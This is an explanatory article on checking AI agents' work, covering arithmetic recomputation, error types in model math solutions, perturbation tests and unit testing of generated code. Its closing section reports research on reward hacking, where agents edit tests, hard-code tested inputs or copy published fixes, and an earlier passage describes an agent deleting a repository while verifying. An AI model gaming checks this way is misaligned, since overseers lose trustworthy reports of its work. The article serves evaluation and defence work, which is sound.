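Most of the benefit came on problems that a model could already solve some of the time, since pointing out a slip doesn't give a model a method it lacks. The researchers grouped problems by how many of four uninterrupted attempts had succeeded and measured the gain on a fifth. For Qwen3-30B, problems with one to three successes accounted for about 82% of the net gain. The number of problems it solved in all five attempts rose from 796 to 958. For Qwen3-4B, the weakest of the three models, that number rose from 254 to 255.

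The experiment compares interrupted models with uninterrupted ones, so part of the gain could come from pausing and writing more. Interrupting a third group at random points would show how much of the gain depends on finding a real error. All three models tested are also small, and the gains may differ for the strongest current systems.

The detector found a failed equation in 22–72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. When it found one, feedback led to a correct final answer in 21–51% of cases.

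A failed equation is also weak evidence that the final answer is wrong. Without the checker, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong. If the detector flagged 72% of those, the highest rate for any of the models, the flagged wrong answers would make up 27% of all answers. But it flagged more than half of all answers, so at least a quarter of all answers must have contained a failed equation and still ended correctly. That is about four in ten of the model's correct answers. Some of these flags will mark real slips that the model later noticed or that didn't affect the result, and others will be false alarms. The published figures don't separate the two. An unnecessary flag during writing wastes a few tokens, but a verifier that rejected every answer with a failed equation would have thrown out all of those correct answers.

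### How many failed equations a pass allows

A checker can reject fewer solutions by tolerating some failed equations. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) requires 80% of a solution's equations to be correct, and uses this check to help choose training data. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, writes eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem, trains on those that pass a filter, and repeats the process for five rounds. A solution passes if its final answer is correct and it passes the arithmetic check, a consistency check and a check for implausible values, such as a negative number of people.

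The arithmetic check uses a pattern search to find equations with two numbers and a result. SymPy evaluates the left side of each, which must come within one millionth of the stated result. The solution passes if

correct equations / equations found ≥ 0.8

Zhang set the threshold at 80% rather than 100% to allow for minor parsing failures. A solution with one to four equations passes only if all of them are correct, but a solution with five can have one wrong, and a solution with ten can have two wrong. The paper illustrates the method with a solution that states 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the correct answer, 45. If that solution also contained four correct equations, it would pass the arithmetic check. This contradicts the paper's summary, which says that every arithmetic step the program can parse is "confirmed correct".

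The crate passage shows how easily the share of correct equations can change. Written in symbols, and with a tolerance for rounding, the version with the $62.70 slip has three correct equations out of four and fails. If the agent then double-checks its work by adding the equation "902.70 − 840 = 62.70", the share rises to four out of five, because the subtraction is correct. The solution now passes, even though the agent has only confirmed its slip. The rule also gives every equation equal weight, however many later values depend on it.

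"902.70 / 48 = 18.81" would also fail under Zhang's actual tolerance, even though the agent rounded correctly. This matters less for school problems, which mostly use whole numbers, than it would for accounting.

If fewer than 500 solutions pass the whole filter in a round, the arithmetic threshold drops to 50%, so a solution can pass with half its equations wrong. Zhang included this fallback because the model produces fewer correct solutions in early rounds, which means the check is most lenient when the model is least reliable.

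A solution in which the program finds no equations passes automatically, because the rule sets its share to 100%. The original crate passage, written in words, would pass even if its numbers were wrong. After five rounds of training with a filter that looked only at final answers, 20.9% of the model's correct-answer solutions contained no equation that the program could find. The arithmetic check rejected 15.3% of the correct-answer solutions and passed 84.7%, so about a quarter of those it passed had no equations to check. For the model trained with the full filter, the share was about one in eight.

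Zhang argues that these gaps cause missed errors rather than wrongful rejections. That trade-off is reasonable when collecting training data, where the final answer has already passed a separate check, but less so for a calculation someone will rely on.

The model trained with the full filter also wrote more equations, averaging 5.8 per solution compared with 4.4 under the answer-only filter. This gives the program more to check, but it also makes the average solution long enough to pass with a wrong equation.

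Zhang estimates a false-reject rate of 1.8% for the model trained with the full filter, based on a manual audit of 100 rejected solutions. The 1.8% is probably a share of all solutions with correct answers, because a share of the 100 audited solutions would be a whole-number percentage. The arithmetic check rejected 9.1% of the solutions with correct answers, so if this reading is right, about one in five of those rejections was a mistake.

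Training with the full filter raised accuracy on GSM8K from 80.5% to 91.0%. Filtering by final answer alone gave 85.8%, and keeping one random solution per problem gave 73.2%. The full filter's lead of about five points over final-answer filtering is larger than the one or two points by which repeated evaluations of the same model varied. But the lead can't be credited to recomputation alone, because no version of the experiment used the arithmetic check without the other two checks. In the first round, the arithmetic check rejected 15.9% of the solutions with correct answers, while the full filter removed about 34%.

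The consistency check is meant to catch values that change without explanation, but it too is lenient. It flags a quantity only if its value changes by more than 50% between mentions that are more than two steps apart. Copying $840 as $804 changes the value by about 4%, so the check would miss that error.

### Rechecking by the same model

Asking the agent to check its own work is simpler than building an extractor, and it covers steps written in prose, but the evidence that it works is weak. Elimelech and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Jie Huang and colleagues and by Kamoi and colleagues, which found that asking a model to reconsider its reasoning without outside feedback can fail to improve accuracy and can even reduce it. They also cite a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues, whose title gives the main finding: *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error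 Location*. A model that can't find its mistake will reaffirm the wrong result. Newer models may be better at this, but a model that rereads its own solution still starts from the text that contains the mistake.

A program that evaluates 0.08 × 840 doesn't use the agent's answer, so the $62.70 can't influence the result. The program can also identify the wrong line for the agent, information that Tyen and colleagues found models need. The two methods therefore work well together, with the program locating the error and the model repairing it.

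Only the program's arithmetic is independent of the agent, because the agent may still choose what to compute, as it does in Nguyen and Bagci's system and in the filing audits.

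## Mathematical errors that recomputation misses

Suppose the supplier's terms set freight at 8% of the part of an order above $500. The agent overlooks the threshold and applies 8% to the whole $840. The correct freight is 0.08 × 340 = $27.20, which brings the total to $867.20 and the cost per crate to about $18.07, but the agent reports $18.90. A program that recomputes the agent's four segments finds no error, because 8% of $840 is $67.20 and the later values follow from it. Recomputing from the order instead of the agent's numbers also misses the error if the program uses the agent's formula, since the number of crates, the price and the rate are all correct.

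### Seven causes and the checks that would catch them

**Misread problem.** A warning sign in the crate example is that the $500 never appears in the calculation. A program can list the numbers in a problem that the agent hasn't used, although the list will include harmless ones such as dates. If the problem sets conditions on the answer, a checker can also test the answer against them. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the smallest number of eggs a friend could own if there are at least 200 and one is left over when they are packed in boxes of 12 or of 13. Llama-3.3-70B multiplied 12 by 13, added 1 and answered 157. The arithmetic is correct, but 157 is less than 200, and the right answer is 313.

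**Wrong formula.** Suppose a shop buys the crates at $18.07 and wants a profit of 20% of its selling price. The agent multiplies by 1.2 and gets $21.68. The multiplication is correct, but the formula adds 20% of the cost instead of 20% of the selling price. Working backwards reveals the mistake, because the profit of $3.61 is only 16.7% of $21.68. The agent should have divided by 0.8, which gives $22.59.

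Recomputation doesn't catch wrong inputs. If an agent takes a price of $17.50 from last year's price list, it may copy the number correctly, and recomputing every later value will find no error. Only a comparison with another source, such as the supplier's latest invoice, can show that the price is out of date. Recording the source and date of each input makes that comparison easier.

**Missing case.** An agent looking for the cheapest of three suppliers may price only two. If the possibilities are finite, a program can list them all and check that the agent covered each one. Such omissions are common in logic puzzles. On *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, missed or wrongly added cases made up 50% to 64% of each model's errors, while misread rules made up 12% to 26%. All but one model missed valid cases at least 2.4 times as often as they added invalid ones.

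An agent may assume, without saying so, that a supplier's price includes sales tax. If the price excludes tax, the calculated cost will be too low even though every equation is correct, and a reviewer won't find the assumption written anywhere. Requiring the agent to list its assumptions before it calculates lets a person check them, though the agent may leave out the ones it hasn't noticed.

**Gap between valid segments.** Suppose another supplier charges a flat $18.20 per crate, delivered. For 48 crates, the original supplier is cheaper at $18.07 per crate, and the agent concludes that it will also be cheaper for 200. But the original supplier charges no freight on the first $500 of an order, and the saving per crate shrinks as the order grows. For an order of *n* crates worth more than $500, its price per crate is 18.90 − 40/*n* dollars, which comes to $18.70 for 200 crates, more than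 the other supplier's $18.20. Both prices for 48 crates are correct, but the agent applied them to a different quantity. Rerunning the formula with 200 would catch the mistake.

Recomputation can miss a mathematical error written in prose. For example, the sentence "doubling the order would double the freight" contains no number for a program to extract. It is wrong because doubling the order to 96 crates raises the freight from $27.20 to $94.40, which is more than triple. A language model or a person has to turn the sentence into a formula before a program can check it.

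In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) tested how well automated checks find errors in prose. They took 60 clean solutions to engineering problems and misstated a rule or formula in each without changing any digits. Their mechanical checks, which include recomputing the arithmetic, caught none of the 60. Four LLM judges caught at most about a third.

An agent can also check for some of these errors while it works. Yoshida and colleagues added five questions to the prompt, such as whether the model had extracted every condition in the text. Across 4,300 problems, this reduced the average number of wrong answers from 692 to 443 for Qwen3-32B, but only from 1,111 to 1,079 for Llama-3.3-70B.

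### How many wrong answers contain an arithmetic error

Yoshida and colleagues also manually classified 583 wrong answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave to problems from MATH, a benchmark covering secondary school to early university level. Some answers contained several kinds of error, so the counts add up to more than 583.

| Kind of error | Answers | Can recomputation catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic, such as using a theorem whose conditions don't hold | 230 | rarely |
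| Misunderstood problem | 185 | no |
| Arithmetic, algebra or counting | 135 | 100 at most |
| Right result, but wrong value given as the final answer | 37 | yes, if it compares the two |
| Misremembered or confused mathematics | 32 | sometimes |
| No real error | 15 | not applicable |

The 135 answers in the third row are 23% of the total. Of these, 61 have wrong numerical calculations and 39 have wrong algebra. The other 35 miscount a set or misjudge the size of numbers, which often leaves no equation to recompute. A segment audit would therefore have found a faulty calculation in at most 17% of all the answers. Comparing the final answer with the last derived value could have raised that to just under a quarter.

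Studies of other kinds of problems give very different shares. Gull and colleagues generated exam-style engineering problems from 150 templates, and three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models. Calculation slips were the most common error for every model, and the majority of errors for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B. The experts recorded only the most fundamental error in each answer, so they classed an answer as a calculation slip only if its set-up and formula were right.

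In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, Liang Zhang (2025) gave four models arithmetic, algebra and number theory tasks designed to cause errors. Procedural slips were the most common errors, and conceptual misunderstandings were rarer. *DeduCE* (2025) also reports more calculation errors than errors of logic or comprehension, but it counts later errors caused by a slip as calculation errors, which may inflate their share.

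On competition problems, logical errors are more common than computational ones. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025) attributes 39% of GPT-4o-mini's errors to logic and 5% to computation. For a Gemini model the shares were 18% and 11%, and for a DeepSeek model both were 30%. The DeepSeek percentages are consistent with a total of only ten errors, so the even split is weak evidence that the model makes both kinds equally often.

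Some of the disagreement comes from how errors are labelled. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) labels a wrong answer "logical" if it contains any reasoning error, even if it also contains an arithmetic slip. This understates how many answers recomputation could flag.

The type of problem probably matters more. A textbook engineering problem usually calls for a known formula, so much of the remaining difficulty is calculation. In a competition problem, the hard part is finding an approach. Gull and colleagues found that conceptual errors were rarer on their easy problems than on harder ones. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Countdown puzzles, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, but planning errors were much more common with four.

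### How the errors change as models improve

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared solutions from 15 models and found that more capable models made fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. They were more likely to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. LLM judges found such solutions harder to reject. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The experiment didn't test recomputation, but a solution that continues consistently from a missed case will pass that check too.

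The engineering results don't fit this trend neatly. Of the four models whose errors the experts read, the weakest, gpt-oss-20b, made the most conceptual errors, while the stronger ones mostly made calculation slips. One reason may be that GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B produced these answers with their separate reasoning stage switched off. When Gull and colleagues switched it on, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, and on a subset of the problems the share of its correct answers that contained a flagged calculation roughly halved. The share of errors that recomputation can catch therefore depends on the model's settings as well as its strength, so a figure from one system may not hold for another.

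### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how often correct answers rest on unsound reasoning. Their dataset has 204 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenMathReasoning, a collection used to train models. Of these, 58 require a proof and 146 an answer. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the solutions.

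Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then judged the reasoning, with access to the official solutions. Three different experts reviewed each judgment in turn. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. The table covers the 146 problems that require an answer.

| Source | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
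|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound. About half of the correct answers therefore came from flawed reasoning, including all 13 correct answers to IMO problems. The main error was a logical fallacy in 59.8% of the flawed solutions and a guess in 34.1%. Calculation errors, mishandled inequalities and circular arguments together made up the other 6% or so, so recomputing the arithmetic would have exposed very few of the flawed solutions.

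In one of the guesses, the problem gives f(0) = 1008 and two conditions that hold for every x:

f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)

f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5)

The task is to find f(2016)/2016, given that f(x + 4) − f(x) is at most 2(x + 1) and f(x + 12) − f(x) is at least 6(x + 5). The model assumed that f is quadratic, solved for its coefficients and got 504, which is correct. Its calculations are also correct, but nothing in the problem justifies that assumption. A valid solution applies the first condition at x, x + 4 and x + 8 and adds the results, which shows that f(x + 12) − f(x) is at most 6(x + 5). The second condition makes it at least 6(x + 5), so f must rise by exactly 2(x + 1) from x to x + 4. An LLM judge that checks only whether an assumption is consistent with the problem, as VeryTrace's does, could also accept this one, because a quadratic function can satisfy both conditions.

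Recomputation can miss even a plain algebra error. In a geometry solution, the model simplified 5(x − 3)/(x − 5) to 3, which happened to be the right answer to the problem. Substituting x = 10 would expose the error, because the expression then equals 7. But the checker that Elimelech and colleagues built would skip this equation because x appears on only one side.

Guo and colleagues applied a strict standard to hard problems, so half is too high a figure to assume for routine work. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) give a lower one. They trained a language model to find faulty steps and ran it eight times on each of 674,000 mathematical solutions from a training dataset that had been filtered by final answer. It flagged an error in 53,700 of them at least six times. Experts read 50 of the flagged solutions and confirmed a fault in 44, so about 7% of the whole dataset is flawed. The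 true share is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out errors the model missed. In 19 of the 44 confirmed cases, the solution had changed the problem or added a false condition. Recomputation would pass such a solution as long as its calculations were correct.

The errors in solutions that reach correct answers can also be mostly arithmetic. Experts labelled 300 engineering solutions for Gull and colleagues and found 178 wrong steps in solutions with correct answers, of which 175 were calculation slips.

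The stroke-risk example from TRUST shows why bad reasoning can matter even when the answer is correct. Both traces reach the correct score of 2, with one point each for high blood pressure and diabetes, but Huang and colleagues count four errors in the faulty one. It confuses the patient's age with other readings, infers high blood pressure from his raised creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function), skips the rule that adds a point for ages 65 to 74, and merges the separate rules for vascular disease and sex.

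Both traces pass recomputation, because 1 + 1 is 2 in each. The faulty method would fail on other patients. If the man's creatinine were normal, it would miss his high blood pressure and give a score of 1. If he were 70, it would skip the extra point for age and give 2 instead of 3. Huang and colleagues constructed the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur in practice.

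### A check covers only the statement it receives

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes between the claim a person makes, the artefact a tool runs, and the tool's verdict. In the crate example, the claim is that a crate costs $18.90 under the supplier's terms. The artefact is the formula (840 + 0.08 × 840) ÷ 48, and the verdict is that it equals 18.90. The verdict is right about the formula, but no tool checks whether the formula matches the terms. Eigner and colleagues call that match "fidelity".

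The same problem affects formal proof, the strictest kind of mechanical check. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, but someone must first translate the theorem into Lean's language. If the translator writes "prime" where the author wrote "odd", Lean may accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Lean's conventions can also mislead. Its library sets the greatest lower bound of an empty set to 0, so an undefined quantity can look well defined. Eigner and colleagues cite a proof by Bastounis and colleagues that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful.

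Sometimes a claim is ambiguous. Eigner and colleagues gave their system the statement that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the statement is true if 0.37 is a rounded figure and false if it is exact. The system tested both readings in Lean and in the algebra system Wolfram Language, and each refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. Only whoever wrote the statement can say which reading was meant.

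Agreement between different tools doesn't settle the matter either, since three programs that each charge 8% on the full $840 will all give $18.90.

### Changing one number at a time

An auditor can look for such mismatches with a perturbation test. The auditor changes one condition or number that should affect the result, then reruns the check. If the check still passes, it probably never used that item.

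The table applies the test to the agent's answer of $18.90. Each row changes only one item in the order or the supplier's terms.

| Change | Agent's formula gives | Does $18.90 still pass? | Correct cost per crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per crate to $20 | $21.60 | no | $20.77 |
| Freight rate to 10% | $19.25 | no | $18.21 |
| Freight threshold to $600 | $18.90 | yes | $17.90 |
| Number of crates to 60 | $18.90 | yes | $18.23 |

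The auditor only needs to know that the threshold should affect the cost, and doesn't need the last column. Since $18.90 still passes when the threshold changes, the formula must fail to account for it. In the last row, the agent's formula does use the number of crates, but it multiplies by that number and later divides by it, so the number cancels out. A pass after a change is therefore a reason to look at the formula, but it doesn't prove that an item is missing.

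The auditor also has to choose a change that should alter the result. If the terms had set freight at 8% of the whole order for any order above $500, raising the threshold to $600 would correctly leave the freight on an $840 order unchanged, and only a threshold of $840 or more would test the rule. The method can also miss a number that the agent used wrongly. If a formula charged freight on the first $500 instead of the rest, its result would still change with the threshold, so the formula would look correct.

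Changing an input that should not affect the answer is also useful. In the stroke-risk example, lowering the creatinine level should leave the score at 2, but following the faulty trace would lower it to 1. This test takes more work than the one in the crate example because a program can't rerun a trace written in prose. The agent has to solve the altered problem again, and it may reason differently the second time.

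Eigner and colleagues include perturbation tests in a longer audit that also translates each artefact back into plain language to compare it with the original claim. They didn't run this audit on their own example and haven't measured how often it finds a mismatch.

### Why local slips are still worth catching

A check that finds only local slips is still useful if slips are common, easy to find and likely to carry into later steps. Slips were common for some models in the engineering tests. Gull and colleagues recomputed the arithmetic in correct answers from 11 models and flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% to 23.2% of them, depending on the model. The flags were also reliable, as 171 of the 189 that an expert ruled on marked real slips.

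According to *DeduCE*, calculation errors carry through to later steps, as the wrong freight charge of $62.70 did. Catching one early can therefore prevent several wrong values, which helps explain the gains from checking equations while a model writes. Longer solutions also leave more room for error. Gull and colleagues found that each additional intermediate value in the reference solution raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth.

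But recomputation doesn't catch every calculation slip. In the engineering study, nearly all the wrong steps behind correct answers were calculation slips, yet the arithmetic check and an LLM judge together found only 36% of the wrong steps.

Recomputation will probably also find fewer errors as agents do more of their arithmetic with tools. When Gull and colleagues offered GPT-5.4 mini a Python interpreter, the model used it on only 18% of the problems, but fewer of its correct answers contained a flagged calculation. An interpreter would not have helped with the crate order, because it would have given the same result for 8% of $840.

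## Running the available unit tests on generated code

Unit tests can catch the freight mistake that recomputation missed, provided that their author read the supplier's terms correctly. Suppose a shop's ordering program charges freight at 8% of the whole order, and someone reports that the first $500 should be exempt. A test based on the terms calls the freight function with $840 and checks that it returns $27.20. The existing code returns $67.20, so the test fails. An agent then submits a patch that subtracts $500 from the order value and charges 8% of the rest. The test now passes, but the freight on an empty order has changed from zero to minus $40, an error that only a test of previously correct behavior would catch.

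### The procedure

SWE-bench provides the standard arrangement, which has two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the patch is in place, like the $840 test. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should continue to, like a test that an empty order costs nothing to ship. A check that uses both groups has six steps:

1. Find the tests that bear on the change.
2. Run them on the old code and record each result.
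3. Apply the agent's patch in a clean copy of the code.
4. Run both groups of tests.
5. Rerun any suspicious failures.
6. Keep the log.

For the first step, SWE-bench uses the test files that the developers edited when they fixed the issue. This can leave out tests that matter. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran all of the developers' tests on 877 patches from three agents that had passed the tests SWE-bench selects. Depending on the agent, 7.2% to 8.4% of the patches failed a test that the developers' own fix passed. One of these patches changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, and a test of the matching decoder failed. Running the whole suite is therefore safer. If that takes too long, a tracing tool can record which tests execute the changed functions.

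The second step shows which group each test belongs to. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests before and after applying the developers' fix, which gives four combinations:

| Before the fix | After the fix | Use in SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | must pass, to show that the patch resolves the issue |
| passes | passes | must pass, to show that existing behaviour still works |
| fails | fails | ignored |
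| passes | fails | ignored |

Everyday work usually has no reference solution, so an auditor has only the "before" results. Tests that pass go into the second group. For each test that fails, someone has to decide from the task description whether the patch should fix it, and exclude unrelated failures, which would otherwise count against every patch.

The third step needs a clean copy because the agent's own workspace may contain leftover files, extra packages or damage. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an agent that was told to verify its work and deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This also removed a script the task required, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction. The auditor therefore resets the code to a recorded version, installs the required packages in fixed versions, and transfers only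 the patch.

In the fourth step, every test in both groups has to pass. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues count a missing result as a failure, so a patch that prevents any of these tests from running fails.

An auditor should log enough detail for someone else to repeat the check. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) lists the commands, results, timeouts and repeat runs among the records needed to reproduce its comparisons. The auditor should also record the code version and the first failure of any test that later passes.

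### Who writes the tests

Existing tests reflect what the developers intended, and the agent had no part in writing them. But they mostly cover behaviour that already works, so they tend to catch only regressions. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) points out that a reported issue doesn't necessarily come with a test that triggers the bug.

The person setting the task can fill this gap by writing a test before the agent starts. If there is a reference solution, the new test should fail without it and pass with it. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) describes two benchmarks that judge tests this way. One of them, TDD-Bench Verified, includes 449 of the 500 human-reviewed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It leaves out the other 51 because their tests had no coverage or didn't change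 from fail to pass, so even human-reviewed tests are worth checking.

The agent can also write its own tests, which takes little effort and works where nobody else has written any. However, the code and the tests can share a misunderstanding. If the agent wrongly calculates freight as 8% of the whole order, it will write a function that returns $67.20 for an $840 order and a test that checks for $67.20. The test will pass, but this only confirms that the agent was consistent. Such tests can still reveal crashes and slips, like typing 0.8 instead of 0.08.

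Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied how much these tests help. They examined runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, in which each model could decide whether to write tests. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because the models differ in many other ways, the researchers also changed the instructions for four of them and compared each with its earlier results on the same 500 tasks.

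| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Agents told not to write test files could still run existing tests or try out code on the command line, so the comparison measures the value of new test files, not of testing in general.

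The experiment also doesn't measure how often a patch that passes the agent's own tests is correct, which an auditor would want to know. When agents ran the tests they had written, the command ended in an error about 20% of the time on tasks they went on to solve and 21% of the time on tasks they didn't. This suggests that an agent's own test results are a poor predictor of whether it will succeed, though the comparison is rough because it includes early attempts and errors unrelated to the tests.

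The content of the test files may help explain this. On the tasks it solved and wrote tests for, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 statements that print a value and only 5 that check one. Because a print statement can't fail a test, the agent has to read the value and decide whether it looks right, and any misunderstanding it started with can affect that judgment.

A separate reviewer may notice what the agent misread. Zhang and colleagues used another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as the reviewer. It started afresh with the task description and could run its own checks. Across seven coding models, its feedback raised the average share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by 3.9 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on how the review was set up, and added at most 4% to the cost. Having agents recheck their own work when they were about to finish changed the average by −0.5 to +6.2 points, and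 the versions with the largest gains cost about 50% more.

A fresh start doesn't fully explain why the separate reviewer does better. If inherited misunderstandings were the main problem, a reviewer who read the agent's full trace should do worse. Reading it made no consistent difference on SWE-bench Verified, and it helped on a set of command-line tasks.

### When no test covers the change

If no test exercises the changed code, the result should be recorded as "not checked" rather than "passed". A script that checks only for failed tests will report success when there are no tests, just as the arithmetic filter in the GSM8K experiment passed solutions with no equations.

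It helps to record the two groups separately. If the only freight test is the one for an empty order, a correct patch will pass it, but so will a patch that changes nothing. The record should then show that the tests of existing behaviour passed and that the fix was not checked, even if a thousand tests elsewhere in the program passed.

Tracing can also reveal gaps in a large test suite. If none of the tests calls the freight function, they provide no evidence about it. Tests that do call it may still check something else, so a person or a language model has to read them to see which values they compare.

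### Tests that fail at random

Some tests, called flaky tests, pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the code. Common causes include timing, network connections and files left behind by another test.

Even rare random failures matter when every test has to pass. SWE-bench tasks from the astronomy library astropy have an average of about 212 tests. If each test fails spuriously 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a correct patch has at least one failure is

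1 − 0.999²¹² ≈ 0.19

or about 19%. With 51 tests it would be about 5%. If the failures share a cause, such as a network outage, they will cluster in fewer runs and the chance will be lower.

Measured rates of intermittent test failure vary widely. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) reports intermittent failures in 7 of the 2,162 saved program versions it tested. For one version, the test suite failed in 5 of 30 runs. Three others together caused failures in only 17 of 64,860 test runs.

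Rerunning a failed test and accepting a pass on the second try prevents most wrongful rejections of correct patches. In the example with 212 tests, a correct patch would then be rejected only if the same test failed twice in a row, which has about a 0.02% chance of happening. But this rule can hide real bugs. Suppose a patch introduces a timing error that makes a test fail one time in six. A single run catches the error 17% of the time. With one rerun allowed, the patch is rejected only if both runs fail, which happens about 3% of the time.

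It is better to check whether the test is also unstable without the patch. Wang and colleagues reran suspicious tests 20 times on the developers' own fix to filter out the unstable ones. An auditor who has no reference solution can rerun pass-to-pass tests on the old code. Fail-to-pass tests are supposed to fail on the old code, so the auditor can only rerun them with the patch and record how often they pass.

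Twenty runs have a 97% chance of exposing a test that fails one time in six, but only a 2% chance of exposing one that fails one time in a thousand. Researchers who want to find such tests use far more runs. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a study of unstable tests at Uber, ran each test 1,000 times to capture a failure, and *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) cites an earlier project that ran whole test suites 10,000 times. Most auditors could not do this for every patch, but they could do it occasionally for a suite and keep a list of its unstable tests.

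If a test fails because an earlier one left a file behind, it will pass when run alone. So it is worth rerunning a failed test both by itself and with the other tests in their original order.

Flaky tests can also make a patch look better than it is. If a test happens to fail on the old code and then pass on the patched code, it looks like a fail-to-pass test, and even an empty patch could appear to fix it. Running the test a few times on the old code makes this mistake less likely.

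### Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

An agent can make tests pass by altering them or by writing code that gives the right result only for the tested inputs. Researchers call this reward hacking. An honest mistake passes only if the tests happen not to cover it, whereas an agent that is reward hacking is looking for a way to pass.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents do this by giving them tasks that no honest solution can pass. One task asks for a function that counts numbers with certain properties. There are two such numbers between 10 and 20, but the researchers changed the test to expect three. The instructions told agents to follow the description and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so any agent that passed had broken the instructions. The researchers built 349 such tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103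 from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter programming problems. Each task has one version with a wrong expected result and another with two contradictory requirements.

METR, an evaluation organisation, describes the reward hacking it saw on ordinary, solvable tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Rogero (2026) collects later findings in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, including some from METR and from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The table shows how much the rates of reward hacking differ.

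| Reported in | Model | Tasks | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one wrong test | passes | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | passes | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one wrong test | passes | 2.9% |
| METR | o3 | HCAST, mainly software tasks | runs with reward hacking | 0.7% |
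| METR | o3 | RE-Bench, AI research tasks | runs with reward hacking | about 30% |
| Rogero, from METR | Claude Opus 4.6 | early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark | runs with an attempt | about 80% |
| Rogero, from Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | successes that used a known solution | 63% |

The ImpossibleBench rates measure what agents do when honest work can't succeed, so they don't tell us what share of passing patches in everyday use is fraudulent. METR's figures for o3 come closer to measuring that share, and suggest that it depends heavily on the setting. On RE-Bench, the model could see the entire scoring function, which METR gives as one possible reason for the higher rate there. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

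Cursor's 63% figure comes from another AI model's review of 731 runs and measures something different again. An agent that finds and copies the published fix hasn't shown that it can solve the problem, so copying makes benchmark results unreliable. But a copied fix may work well for a company that only wants its software repaired.

It is unclear whether more capable models do this more often. Rogero reports that two of three comparisons found that they generally do, though one developer's models were an exception in each, and that the third found the opposite. The problem persists in newer models. According to Rogero, METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

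### Defences

The simplest defence against agents editing the tests is to restore the original test files after applying the agent's patch, just before scoring. In the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues described in 2023, the test files are added before the patch, so the patch could change them. Restoring the files worked well in ImpossibleBench against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It does not prevent agents from writing code that fits only the tested inputs, and GPT-5 and o3 cheated in a wider range of ways.

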